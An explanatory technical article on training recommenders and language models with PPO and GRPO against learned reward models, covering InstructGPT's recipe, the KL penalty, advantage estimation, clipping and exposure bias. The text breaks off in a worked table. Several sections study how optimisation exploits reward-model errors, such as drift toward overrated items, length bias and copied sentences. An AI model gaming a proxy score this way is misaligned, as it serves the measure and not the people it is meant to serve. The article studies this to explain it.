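# Proximal Policy Optimisation with a learned reward model, and what happens when the reward is weak in recommendation

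## Recommenders, logged feedback and learned rewards

Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that researchers at OpenAI published in 2017. The model being trained produces outputs, each output receives a reward, and PPO makes the outputs with high rewards more likely. PPO is best known for its use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind ChatGPT and many other assistants. In RLHF, the rewards come from a reward model, a second model trained on human judgements to predict how good an output is. It replaces human judges during training because paying people to judge every output would cost too much.

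Developers of recommender systems, the software that chooses which films, products or videos a person sees, have taken up the same method. An accurate reward model is harder to build for recommendation than for language models. A labeller can read any answer a language model writes, but a shop or video service has feedback only on items it has already shown, and each user has seen only a tiny part of the catalogue. If the reward model overrates some of the items a user hasn't seen, training can push the recommender towards them. In some studies, recommendations became much worse as the reward model's scores rose, while in others, live tests showed gains.

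### From a user's history to an item

Recommenders have traditionally identified each item by an arbitrary number. *IDs That Mean Something* (Li, Salah and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of book #892 and movie #4200. Such numbers make lookup easy, but similar films have unrelated numbers, so the identifiers don't help a system apply what it has learned about one film to another.

A generative recommender produces an item's identifier from the user's history, much as a language model produces words. *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval* (Rajput, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) introduced the common way of doing this. A text encoder first turns an item's title, price, brand and category into a vector, a list of numbers that places similar items close together. The system then finds the nearest of 256 reference vectors in a codebook and records its position as a code. It subtracts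 that reference vector from the original and repeats the process on the remainder with a second codebook, then a third. The three codes form the item's "semantic ID", such as (10, 21, 35). Similar items tend to share their leading codes, so this item should be closer in content to (10, 21, 40) than to (10, 23, 32). If two items have the same three codes, a fourth tells them apart.

To make a recommendation, the model reads the codes of everything the user has interacted with, in chronological order, and generates the next item's codes one by one. The probability of an item is the product of the probabilities of its codes. If the model gives the codes of item (7, 1, 4) probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 in turn, the item has probability 0.03. A search for the most probable code sequences yields a ranked list. According to Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers*,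 most deployed systems pass a hundred to more than a thousand candidates from this list to a separate ranking model, while a few show the first results directly to the user.

Some generative recommenders have no information about an item's content. *Robust Post-Training for Generative Recommenders* (Chidambaram, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) uses models that learn about an item only from the behaviour of the people who interacted with it, so they learn almost nothing about items with few interactions.

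The first stage of training is behaviour cloning. The model trains on pairs of a user's history and the item the user chose next, and learns to assign that item a higher probability given the history. The pairs don't record what the user thought of the choice. An accidental tap on a thumbnail that the user leaves after three seconds and the discovery of a favourite film each contribute one training example. Chidambaram and colleagues point out that the model learns to reproduce both with equal weight.

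A second stage is meant to correct this by adding some measure of value. Chen and colleagues report that developers now usually follow supervised training with reinforcement learning, most often Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that compares each output's reward with the average for a group of samples.

### A recommendation as a one-step decision

In reinforcement learning, the *context* is the information the system uses to choose an action, here the user's history. The *action* is the item it recommends. The *policy* is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over actions for each context. The *reward* is a number that measures how well the action turned out.

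Suppose a catalogue has three films, which a user would rate 3, 4 and 5. A policy that recommends them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has an expected reward of 3.7. If training swaps the first and last probabilities, the expected reward rises to 4.3. Reinforcement learning makes such shifts across all contexts at once.

Treating each recommendation as a separate decision with no later consequences makes the problem a *contextual bandit*. This is a simplification, since tonight's film affects what the user wants tomorrow. Chidambaram and colleagues adopt it because they aim for immediate reward. The same assumption is common in language model training. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), for example, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues give the policy a prompt, score its whole response and end the episode there. The main difficulty in the three-film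 example is that the calculation needs all three ratings, and the log may hold only one of them.

### How a reward model learns

For language models the usual raw material is comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues, whose work produced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, showed labellers between four and nine responses to the same prompt and asked for a ranking. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The reward model reads a prompt x and a response and returns a single number r. The Bradley-Terry model, which Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) set out in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, connects these numbers to choices:

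P(a preferred to b, given x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labeller's actual choice. For a pair in which the labeller preferred a, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

and Ouyang and colleagues average this over all the pairs from a prompt. If the preferred response scores one point higher, the model has given the labeller's choice a probability of 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Only differences matter, so adding ten to every score would change nothing. Ouyang and colleagues therefore fixed the zero point by hand, at the average score of responses that labellers had written themselves.

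These reward models were fairly accurate on the kind of text they had to score. They predicted the choices of labellers who had not supplied training data 69.6% of the time. The labellers who had supplied it agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so there was little room for improvement.

Recommenders seldom have comparisons of this sort. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OneRec*, explain that a video app usually has one chance to respond to a user's request, so it never learns which of two lists the user would have preferred. It has only reactions to individual items, and the reward model learns to predict those. The target is a number when the feedback is a star rating. Chidambaram and colleagues attach a small "reward head" to the recommender itself, which uses the user's history to predict the reward for the latest title.

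With clicks or likes the target is yes or no, and the usual loss is binary cross-entropy:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 if the user liked the item and 0 otherwise, and p is the predicted probability. Deng and colleagues add up such losses for watch time, views, follows and likes. (The first version of OneRec, which their paper describes, used the resulting scores to pick good and bad lists for Direct Preference Optimisation, or DPO, a method that trains on pairs. It did not use PPO.)

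The choice of signal determines what the system optimises for. On the Chinese video app Kuaishou, for example, videos in the single-column view play automatically, so there is no click to record and viewing time becomes an important sign of interest. A reward model trained on viewing time predicts how long people will watch, whether or not they are glad afterwards that they did.

### The reward model as environment, and two meanings of "online"

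In reinforcement learning, the *environment* is whatever receives an action and returns a reward. For a chess program this is the game, and in RLHF it is the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues ran PPO on about 31,000 prompts without human labels. The policy wrote a response, the reward model scored it, and PPO adjusted the policy. In a recommender, the policy reads a logged history and proposes a film, the reward model predicts a rating of, say, 4.6 stars, and PPO makes the policy more likely to recommend that film. The user never sees the recommendation. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023) gives cost as the reason for using a reward model, since asking people about every response is usually infeasible.

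In ordinary use, a reward model that overrates a few obscure items does little harm, because those items rarely come up. During reinforcement learning, however, the policy chooses which items the reward model scores, and it learns to recommend overrated items more often. The reward model's output is a *proxy score*, which may differ from *true quality*, meaning what people would actually think of the items.

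Writers use "online" and "offline" in two senses for this kind of training. The first depends on where the outputs come from. *Interactive Natural Language Processing* (2023), a survey, calls reinforcement learning online when the feedback is on the actions of the model being trained, and offline when it is on actions that something else generated earlier. PPO is online in this sense because it keeps sampling new outputs from the current policy.

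"Online" can also mean that people take part during training. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) reserves "online RLHF" for systems that gather human preferences on new outputs in real time. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same idea as a loop in which each round samples from the current policy, collects new preferences, and updates both the reward model and the policy. By this standard, PPO against a fixed reward model is offline, and Xiong and colleagues call it "offline PPO". Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can repeat the cycle with new comparisons, which would involve people again between rounds, though most of their own comparisons used outputs from the supervised models.

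The term "online result" can also be misleading in recommendation papers. It usually means an A/B test, in which some live users get the new system and others get the old one. A company can run such a test on a system that was trained without interacting with live users.

### What the logs leave out

*Logged feedback*, the record of ratings, clicks and watch times, is sparse. In *KuaiRand*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2022) released a month of data from Kuaishou with 27,285 users, 32,038,725 videos and 322,278,385 ordinary recommendations. That is about 11,800 recommendations per user, so even if no user was shown the same video twice, the average user saw less than 0.04% of the videos in the dataset.

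The gaps are also far from random, because an earlier recommender chose what to show based on what it expected people to like. This is called *exposure bias*. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) stresses that a missing record is therefore ambiguous, because the user may dislike the item or may never have seen it. Position distorts the record further, because people tend to interact with items near the top of a list regardless of their relevance.

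Suppose a service has shown horror films only to horror fans, who rated them highly. A reward model trained on this log may predict high ratings for horror films from all users, and the log contains no ratings from other users to correct the error when the policy starts recommending the films to everyone. In principle, one can correct for this selection by giving more weight to records that the old system was unlikely to produce. Chidambaram and colleagues object that production systems are usually too complex to estimate how likely each record was, and that the weights become very unstable when a system nearly always makes the same choice.

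A more direct remedy is to show some items at random. For two weeks Kuaishou occasionally replaced a video in a user's list with one from a pool of 7,583, without telling the user, and Gao and colleagues collected 1,186,059 reactions this way. The sample is useful but covers a very small part of the catalogue. *KuaiRec* (Gao and Chen, 2022) reports nearly complete data on a smaller scale, from 1,411 users who had seen almost all of 3,327 videos. When Gao and Chen varied how much of the data was missing and how biased the remainder was, the ranking of the recommendation methods they compared changed.

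Researchers met the same problem earlier, when they trained recommenders on learned simulators of users. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Virtual-Taobao*, built simulated customers for the Chinese shopping site Taobao from about 400 million records, and trained a product-search policy on them with TRPO, PPO's predecessor. A powerful algorithm could do well in the simulator and poorly on the real site, and the simulator was more faithful for policies that resembled the historical one. Since that policy is unavailable in practice, they could not penalise distance from it. They noticed, however, that most past actions (vectors of numbers) had a small norm, or length, and so they reduced the reward for long ones:

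r′(s, a) = r(s, a) / (1 + ρ max(‖a‖ − μ, 0))

Here s is the context, μ sets the length at which the penalty starts and ρ sets its strength. In live tests the policy with this constraint always beat the one without it. It also led to a purchase on 10.1% of result pages, compared with 9.6% and 9.8% for two supervised methods. Later simulators use language models, as in Zhang, Liu and colleagues' *LLM-Powered User Simulator for Recommender System* (2024).

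### Scoring a recommender on held-out items

Most studies test a recommender without live users. They hide the item that a user chose next, have the model rank items and record the hidden item's rank. HR@K, the hit rate, is the share of test cases in which the hidden item is in the top K. NDCG@K gives more credit for higher places. A hidden item at rank r scores 1 / log₂(r + 1) if r is at most K and 0 otherwise, and the metric is the average score over all test cases.

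If the hidden items in four test cases land at ranks 1, 3, 7 and 60, three of the four are hits at K = 10, so HR@10 is 0.75. The credits are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 0, so NDCG@10 is about 0.46. If the third item climbs from rank 7 to rank 2, HR@10 stays the same and NDCG@10 rises to 0.53. If the fourth climbs from rank 60 to rank 11, neither metric changes.

Whether training appears to improve a recommender can depend on K, the number of top-ranked items evaluated. Chen and colleagues trained a recommender for office products with GRPO, using a reward based on the logged next item and no learned reward model. NDCG@10 rose from 11.59% to 12.55%, while the hit rate in the top 500 fell from 52.84% to 47.69%. They attribute this to the log containing only one next item per user, which led GRPO to penalise other plausible candidates, including many that similar users chose next.

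The metrics have the same flaw, because they count a film the user never saw as a miss whether the user would have loved it or hated it. The hidden item may also be an accidental click. To address this, Chidambaram and colleagues keep only test cases in which the user rated the hidden item at least 4.5, but this does not show whether the user would have liked the unrated items ranked above it. And because the hidden item often reached the user through an earlier recommender, the test probably favours models that resemble that recommender. A modest fall in HR@K could therefore mean that the recommendations got worse, or that the policy moved to good items outside the log. More generally, Gao and colleagues point out that standard test metrics cannot show how a recommender performs on user-item pairs missing from the test set. A live test can, at least for the reactions it records, but it takes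 time and money and may expose real customers to a worse system.

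## How PPO trains a model against a reward model: the InstructGPT recipe

Three papers from OpenAI established the usual way to run PPO against a learned reward model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) trained GPT-2 to continue book excerpts in a given style and to summarise articles. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) used larger models and concentrated on summarising Reddit posts. For InstructGPT, Ouyang et al. then applied the method to the wide range of instructions OpenAI's customers sent.

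In the Reddit study, people preferred the summaries of a trained 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. Length explains part of this preference, because the policies learned to write longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues estimate that correcting for length lowers their models' scores by about five points.

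InstructGPT's main result was that labellers preferred its responses to those of GPT-3, the model it started from. With both models at 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time (±3 points), or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. These results reflect the whole recipe, including supervised training on responses that labellers wrote. PPO contributed to the improvement, since labellers also preferred the PPO models to models with supervised training alone.

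### One training round

The recipe uses four networks:

- The policy starts as a copy of the supervised model.
- The initial policy is a second copy of the supervised model, which stays fixed and serves as a reference point.
- The reward model, also fixed, scores complete responses.
- The value model reads a prompt and an unfinished response and predicts how much reward is still to come. It trains alongside the policy.

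Ouyang and colleagues trained policies of three sizes, up to 175 billion parameters, but used a reward model and a value model of 6 billion parameters each for all three. Larger reward models were less stable in training and would have greatly increased the compute PPO needed. The value model started as a copy of the reward model.

One round of InstructGPT's training went as follows:

1. The policy generated a response to each of 512 prompts, one token at a time. (A token is a word or part of a word.) The software also needs the probability of each chosen token under the policy that sampled it.
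2. The reward model scored each finished response.
3. The software subtracted a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from the initial policy.
4. The value model's predictions turned the remaining reward into an advantage for each token, a measure of how much better things went than expected.
5. PPO raised the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowered the probability of tokens with negative ones. It did this in eight steps, each on 64 of the responses, and the value model trained on the same data.

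The updated policy then generated the next 512 responses. Training ran for 500 rounds, or 256,000 responses in all, so each of the roughly 31,000 prompts came up about eight times. InstructGPT's training used each batch once, whereas training in both earlier papers made four passes over each batch.

For a generative recommender, the prompt is the user's history and the tokens are the codes of an item's identifier.

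### The KL penalty

The reward that PPO maximises is the reward model's score minus a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy, π₀ the initial policy, and β the strength of the penalty. The log-ratio, and so the penalty, is zero if both policies give a response the same probability and positive if the policy has made it more probable. The average of this log-ratio over the policy's responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise.

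The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log-ratio is a sum with one term per token. The software can therefore penalise each token by its own term. The reward model scores only complete responses, so its score is added at the last token.

Suppose a recommender names an item with three tokens and the reward model gives the item 0.8. Let β be 0.1 and the log-ratios be 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3. The per-token rewards are then −0.02, 0.01 and 0.8 − 0.03 = 0.77. The middle token gets a small bonus because the policy gives it a lower probability than the initial policy did. The log-ratios add up to 0.4, so the policy is about 1.5 times as likely as the initial policy to recommend this item, and the total reward falls from 0.8 to 0.76.

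Ziegler and colleagues give three reasons for the penalty. It encourages variety, since a policy that always produces the same response ends up far from the initial policy. It also keeps the policy's outputs in the range where the reward model's predictions are valid. In their style tasks, it was also part of the task definition, because they asked labellers to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. For a recommender, the second reason probably matters most, because the reward model was trained on so little of the catalogue.

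β sets how heavily distance is penalised relative to reward. Ouyang and colleagues set it to 0.02, and Stiennon and colleagues to 0.05. At 0.02, one extra point of reward offsets the penalty for an increase of 50 in the log-ratio. That is a large increase, but a response may have hundreds of tokens, and small changes to each add up.

An item's identifier has only a few tokens, so the same β may restrain a recommender far less than a language model. If an item's initial probability is one in ten million, raising it to 1 increases the log-ratio by about 16, which at β = 0.02 gives a penalty of only 0.32 points. If the reward model overrates that item by more than this, relative to the alternatives, the penalty can't keep the policy away from it. How much a 0.32-point penalty matters depends on the scale of the reward, so a coefficient copied from a language model paper can't be judged without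 knowing that scale.

A fixed β doesn't fix the distance either. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and adjusted β after each batch:

β ← β (1 + 0.1 e), where e = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

β rises by at most 2% per batch when the policy is farther away than the target distance, and falls when it is closer.

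Staying close to the initial policy also didn't stop the model from doing worse than GPT-3 after PPO on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues tried raising β on the smallest model, up to 100 times its usual value, with the original GPT-3 as the reference point. This sharply reduced the reward and still didn't restore the lost performance. Mixing in ordinary next-word training on GPT-3's original data mostly fixed the problem and barely affected labellers' preferences. The models called InstructGPT include this extra training unless the paper says otherwise.

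### The policy gradient

To improve the policy, the software needs to know how a small change in the policy's parameters θ would change the expected reward. For a single decision, the expected reward is a sum over all possible actions a:

J(θ) = Σ π(a | x) R(x, a)

A catalogue may hold millions of items, and a language model has far more possible responses than that, so nobody can compute this sum. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set out the standard solution. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm: ∇π = π ∇log π. Substituting this gives

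∇J = Σ π(a | x) R(x, a) ∇log π(a | x)

which is an average over actions drawn from the policy itself. The software can therefore sample some actions, multiply each one's ∇log π by its reward, and take the mean. (The KL penalty makes R depend on θ as well, but the extra term averages to zero.)

This estimate is correct on average but very noisy. In the previous section's example, the policy recommended three films with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the user would rate them 3, 4 and 5. Suppose the policy has one adjustable score per film and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. The true gradient for the third film's score is 0.26, so training should raise it. But the estimate is −0.6 if the policy samples the first film, −0.8 if it samples the second and 4 if it samples the third. Because all the ratings are positive, the update always raises the score of the sampled film,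 even if it is the worst one.

The remedy is to subtract a *baseline*, a number that doesn't depend on the action, from the reward. If b is the baseline, its contribution to the average gradient is

b Σ π ∇log π = b Σ ∇π = b ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The baseline therefore leaves the average unchanged and affects only the noise. With the expected rating of 3.7 as the baseline, the three estimates become 0.14, −0.06 and 1.04. Their mean is still 0.26, but their variance falls from 3.50 to 0.16, a factor of about 22. Sampling the worst film now also moves the third film's score in the right direction.

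The advantage is the reward minus the expected reward. For a sequence of tokens, the expected reward depends on what the policy has generated so far, and the value model predicts it. A token can't affect the rewards before it, so its advantage counts only the rewards from that token on.

### Generalised advantage estimation

There are two obvious ways to estimate a token's advantage. One is to add up all the rewards that followed the token and subtract the value model's prediction. This doesn't rely on the value model being accurate, but it includes the randomness of every later token. The other is to measure how much the value model's prediction rises or falls one token later. This is much less noisy, but any error in the value model directly affects the gradient.

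Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, combined the two in a method that they developed for simulated walking robots. It starts from the one-step surprise:

δₜ = rₜ + γ V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here sₜ is the situation before token t (the prompt and the tokens so far), rₜ is the reward for that token and V is the value model's prediction. The advantage adds up the current and later surprises with shrinking weights:

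Aₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

When λ is 0, only the one-step surprise remains. When λ is 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the formula becomes the sum of actual rewards minus V(sₜ), with later rewards discounted by γ. A λ between 0 and 1 balances noise against the value model's errors.

Lowering γ also reduces noise, by giving less weight to delayed rewards. This biases the gradient even if the value model is perfect, whereas lowering λ causes bias only if the value model is wrong. In the 2015 experiments with a two-legged robot, the best results came with γ between 0.99 and 0.995 and λ between 0.96 and 0.99. Stiennon and colleagues set γ to 1 and λ to 0.95. The reward model's score arrived only at the last token, so a lower γ would have reduced the credit for a summary's opening words simply because they came first.

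In the three-token example, let the value model predict 0.5 before the first token, 0.6 before the second and 0.7 before the third. After the last token there is nothing more to come, so the value is 0. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, the calculation runs backwards from the end:

| Token | Reward | Value | Surprise δ | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.7 | 0.77 + 0 − 0.7 = 0.07 | 0.070 |
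| 2 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.01 + 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.11 | 0.11 + 0.95 × 0.070 = 0.177 |
| 1 | −0.02 | 0.5 | −0.02 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.08 | 0.08 + 0.95 × 0.177 = 0.248 |

All three advantages are positive, so PPO will make all the tokens more likely. The first token gets the most credit because the steps after it also turned out better than predicted. With λ = 1 the advantages would be 0.26, 0.18 and 0.07, and with λ = 0 they would be 0.08, 0.11 and 0.07.

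If a recommender picks an item in one step instead of generating its identifier token by token, there is only one reward and one value prediction. The advantage is the reward minus that prediction, and γ and λ have no effect.

### Clipping

Generating responses with a large model is slow, so it is wasteful to use each batch for a single gradient step. After one step, however, the policy has changed, and the batch no longer represents what it would produce. PPO's objective accounts for this with the ratio between the token's current probability and its probability at the time of sampling:

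ρₜ = π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

Multiplying the advantage by this ratio corrects for the change in the token's probability. But maximising ρA without any limit can move the policy much too far on the strength of one batch. PPO's predecessor, TRPO, prevented this with a constraint on the size of each update, which requires relatively complicated second-order calculations. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced the constraint with a simpler objective:

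L = average of min( ρₜ Aₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aₜ )

The clip function leaves ρ unchanged if it is between 1 − ε and 1 + ε and otherwise replaces it with the nearer limit. Ouyang and colleagues used ε = 0.2, so the limits were 0.8 and 1.2.

If earlier steps on the same batch have raised the second token's ratio to 1.3, its advantage of 0.177 gives an unclipped term of 1.3 × 0.177 = 0.230 and a clipped term of 1.2 × 0.177 = 0.212. The objective takes the smaller one, 0.212. This value is the same for any ratio above 1.2, so its gradient is zero and the token no longer contributes to the policy update.

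Taking the minimum makes the rule one-sided, as the other combinations show:

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect on the token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.177 | 1.3 | 0.229 | 0.212 | clipped | no gradient |
| 0.177 | 0.7 | 0.124 | 0.141 | unclipped | probability rises |
| −0.177 | 0.7 | −0.124 | −0.141 | clipped | no gradient |
| −0.177 | 1.3 | −0.229 | −0.212 | unclipped | probability falls |

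For a positive advantage, the gradient vanishes once the ratio exceeds 1 + ε. For a negative advantage, it vanishes once the ratio drops below 1 − ε. In the remaining cases the policy has moved the wrong way, perhaps because an update for some other token had a side effect, and the full gradient remains to bring it back. (The developers of OneRec later altered the clipping rule for their recommender.)

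Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability ratio further outside the clipping range, but it doesn't keep the ratio within that range. All tokens share the same parameters, so updates for other tokens can push a ratio past 1.2, and the clipped term provides no gradient to bring it back. Clipping also has no effect on the first gradient step after sampling, when every ratio is exactly 1, so in InstructGPT's training it could matter only in the last seven of the eight steps in each round.

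The original evidence for clipping comes from seven simulated robotics tasks. Schulman and colleagues (2017) scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping averaged 0.82 with ε = 0.2, 0.76 with ε = 0.1 and 0.70 with ε = 0.3. The same objective without clipping averaged −0.39, which was negative because training went badly wrong on one task. The experiment supports clipping as a way to keep updates stable, but it used small networks and rewards from a physics simulator, so it doesn't test clipping against a faulty reward.

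### Two different limits on movement

Clipping and the KL penalty are easy to confuse because both keep the policy close to an earlier version of itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes them separately. Clipping compares the policy with the version that generated the current batch, while the KL penalty compares it with the initial policy, usually the supervised model.

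The term "KL penalty" adds to the confusion, because the 2017 paper also tested one as an alternative to clipping. That version penalised distance from the previous policy, so it served the same purpose as clipping, but it performed slightly worse, with a best average score of 0.74. In RLHF, "KL penalty" almost always refers to distance from the initial policy.

The difference matters because after each round of PPO, the new policy becomes π_old and all the ratios return to 1. Suppose a recommender initially gives an obscure film a probability of 0.1%, and the reward model overrates it. If each round raises the film's probability by a factor of 1.2, which clipping allows, the probability reaches 3.8% after 20 rounds. InstructGPT's training had 500 rounds, so clipping set no practical limit on how far the policy could move from its starting point.

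The KL penalty does measure the total drift from the starting model. After those 20 rounds the film's log-ratio is about 3.6, so with β = 0.1 each recommendation of it loses 0.36 points of reward. Whether that stops the drift depends on how much the reward model overrates the film. The penalty discourages drift but sets no hard limit on it. Each value of β has a specific best policy, which the next section gives.

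### The value model learns the proxy score

With a separate network that predicts rewards, one might hope that PPO has some protection against a bad reward model. It doesn't, because of what the value model learns from. Its training minimises the squared error

(V(sₜ) − observed return)²

and the observed return consists of the reward model's scores minus the KL penalty. No human judgement enters at this stage. A perfectly trained value model would predict the proxy score perfectly, including its mistakes.

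Suppose a user would rate a policy's usual recommendations 4.0 stars, and the reward model scores them correctly. The policy then recommends a film that the user would rate 3.0, but the reward model scores it 4.6. The value model has learned to predict 4.0, so the advantage is +0.6 when it should be −1.0, and PPO makes the policy more likely to recommend the film again. As the policy recommends it more often, the value model learns to predict 4.6, and the advantage shrinks towards zero. On the developers' charts, the reward rises and then levels off, as it would in successful training.

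Neither λ nor the design of the value model affects whether the reward is right, but a poor value model makes the gradient noisier and, when λ is below 1, somewhat biased. Stiennon and colleagues found it better to keep the value model entirely separate from the policy, because in a shared network, updates to the value model could partly destroy the policy's pretrained abilities early in training.

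New feedback on the policy's own outputs can correct the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues tested this by retraining the reward model 19 times on labels they collected as the policy trained. For summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time over one that used a reward model trained only on the original model's outputs. For the simpler style tasks, the extra labels made little difference.

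Even fresh labels help only to the extent that labellers judge the right thing. The summarisation models in that study mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers used copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. Labellers preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones, but not to the article's first three sentences.

### GRPO: a group average in place of the value model

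The value model takes a lot of memory and compute, because it is often about as large as the policy and has to train at the same time. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, adds that this model may be hard to train well for language models, since it must make a prediction at every token while the reward model usually scores only the last one.

GRPO gets its baseline from a group of samples instead. For each prompt, the policy generates G outputs, and the advantage of output i is

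Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a recommender samples four items for a user and the reward model scores them 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.12, so the advantages are 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Every token of an item gets the same advantage, so GRPO in this form can't tell which token made the difference. (*DeepSeekMath* also tried a version with a reward for each step of a solution.)

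The group average suits reward models trained on comparisons, because only the differences between their scores are meaningful. If a reward model scores every item 0.3 too high for some user, subtracting the average removes the error. GRPO is no better protected than PPO against errors in the scores of particular items, which the subtraction doesn't remove.

Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify noise when the reward is weak. If the four scores were 0.602, 0.600, 0.599 and 0.599, the advantages would be exactly the same as before. A reward model that gives the items nearly equal scores then produces updates as strong as one that scores them far apart, even if the small differences are noise. Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation, mainly to avoid dividing by zero when all the rewards are equal.

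GRPO keeps PPO's ratio and its clipping. It also keeps the KL penalty in its standard form, but moves it out of the reward and into the training objective, where each token contributes

π₀/π − log(π₀/π) − 1

Unlike the log-ratio in PPO's reward, this is never negative. For the three tokens in the worked example, it is about 0.019, 0.005 and 0.041, so the middle token now gets a small penalty instead of a bonus.

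The original experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 mathematics questions, using a learned reward model, 64 sampled answers per question and β = 0.04. The model's accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The policy took only one gradient step after each round of sampling, so all the ratios were still 1 and clipping can't have contributed to the result.

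*DeepSeekMath* also describes an iterative version that retrains the reward model on the policy's newer outputs. At the start of each iteration, the current policy becomes the new reference for the KL penalty. The penalty then no longer measures distance from the supervised model, so drift from that model can accumulate across iterations, much as it does with clipping.

| | PPO, as in InstructGPT | GRPO, as in *DeepSeekMath* |
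| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | value model's prediction | average reward of the group |
| Advantage | separate for each token | same for all tokens of an output |
| Clipping against the sampling policy | yes | yes |
| KL penalty | in the reward | in the training objective |
| Samples per prompt in each round | one | 64 |

The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO saves memory by not storing the value model's weights, but that developers often run it with far more samples per prompt because an output's advantage depends entirely on the others in its group. This may be a good trade-off for a recommender, since an item's identifier takes only a few tokens to generate.

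Both algorithms remain in wide use. Liu and colleagues count PPO among the most widely adopted methods for RLHF in 2026. Shen and colleagues describe PPO as the standard template for training assistants to follow instructions, and call GRPO a turning point for training models to reason. These are researchers' judgements rather than counts of users. GRPO has spread to varied tasks. *DeepDiver* (2025) used it to train a model that searches the web, and *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026), which calls GRPO widely used, applied it to a language model that plays Go.

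Developers use the name GRPO for different objectives. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes GRPO with a KL penalty, while *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) leaves the penalty out, so nothing in the objective ties the policy to its starting point. Both take their rewards from a program that checks whether the answer to a problem is correct. Dropping the penalty is less risky with such a check because it is much harder to exploit than a learned reward model. Recommendation can't rely on this kind of check, since no program can verify whether a person would enjoy a film they haven't seen.

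## What happens to true quality as optimisation proceeds: the gold-reward experiment

When PPO works, the proxy score rises. Whether true quality also rises depends on which outputs the reward model overrates and how far the policy moves towards them. A small calculation illustrates this, and experiments on language models have measured it.

### The best policy for a given KL penalty

For a single context, PPO with a KL penalty tries to find the policy π with the highest value of

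J(π) = Σ π(a) r(a) − β Σ π(a) log [π(a) / π₀(a)]

where r(a) is the proxy score of action a, π₀ the initial policy and β the strength of the penalty. The solution is

π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a) / β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(a) exp(r(a) / β)

Z only makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see that π* is the best policy, take logarithms, which gives r(a) = β log [π*(a) / π₀(a)] + β log Z. Substituting this for r(a) in the first formula leaves

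J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is a penalty that is zero only when π equals π*, so no other policy does as well. A perfect optimiser would reach π*, but real PPO runs may stop well short of it.

*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, compares the probabilities of two outputs under this optimum:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π₀(a) / π₀(b)] × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

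An error of size e in an item's score therefore multiplies its weight by exp(e / β). If the reward model overrates a film by one point, the film's weight is 2.7 times what it should be at β = 1 and 55 times what it should be at β = 0.25. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, overrating the film by just a tenth of a point makes its weight 148 times what it should be.

Take a catalogue of four films and a reward model that is right about three of them:

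| | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
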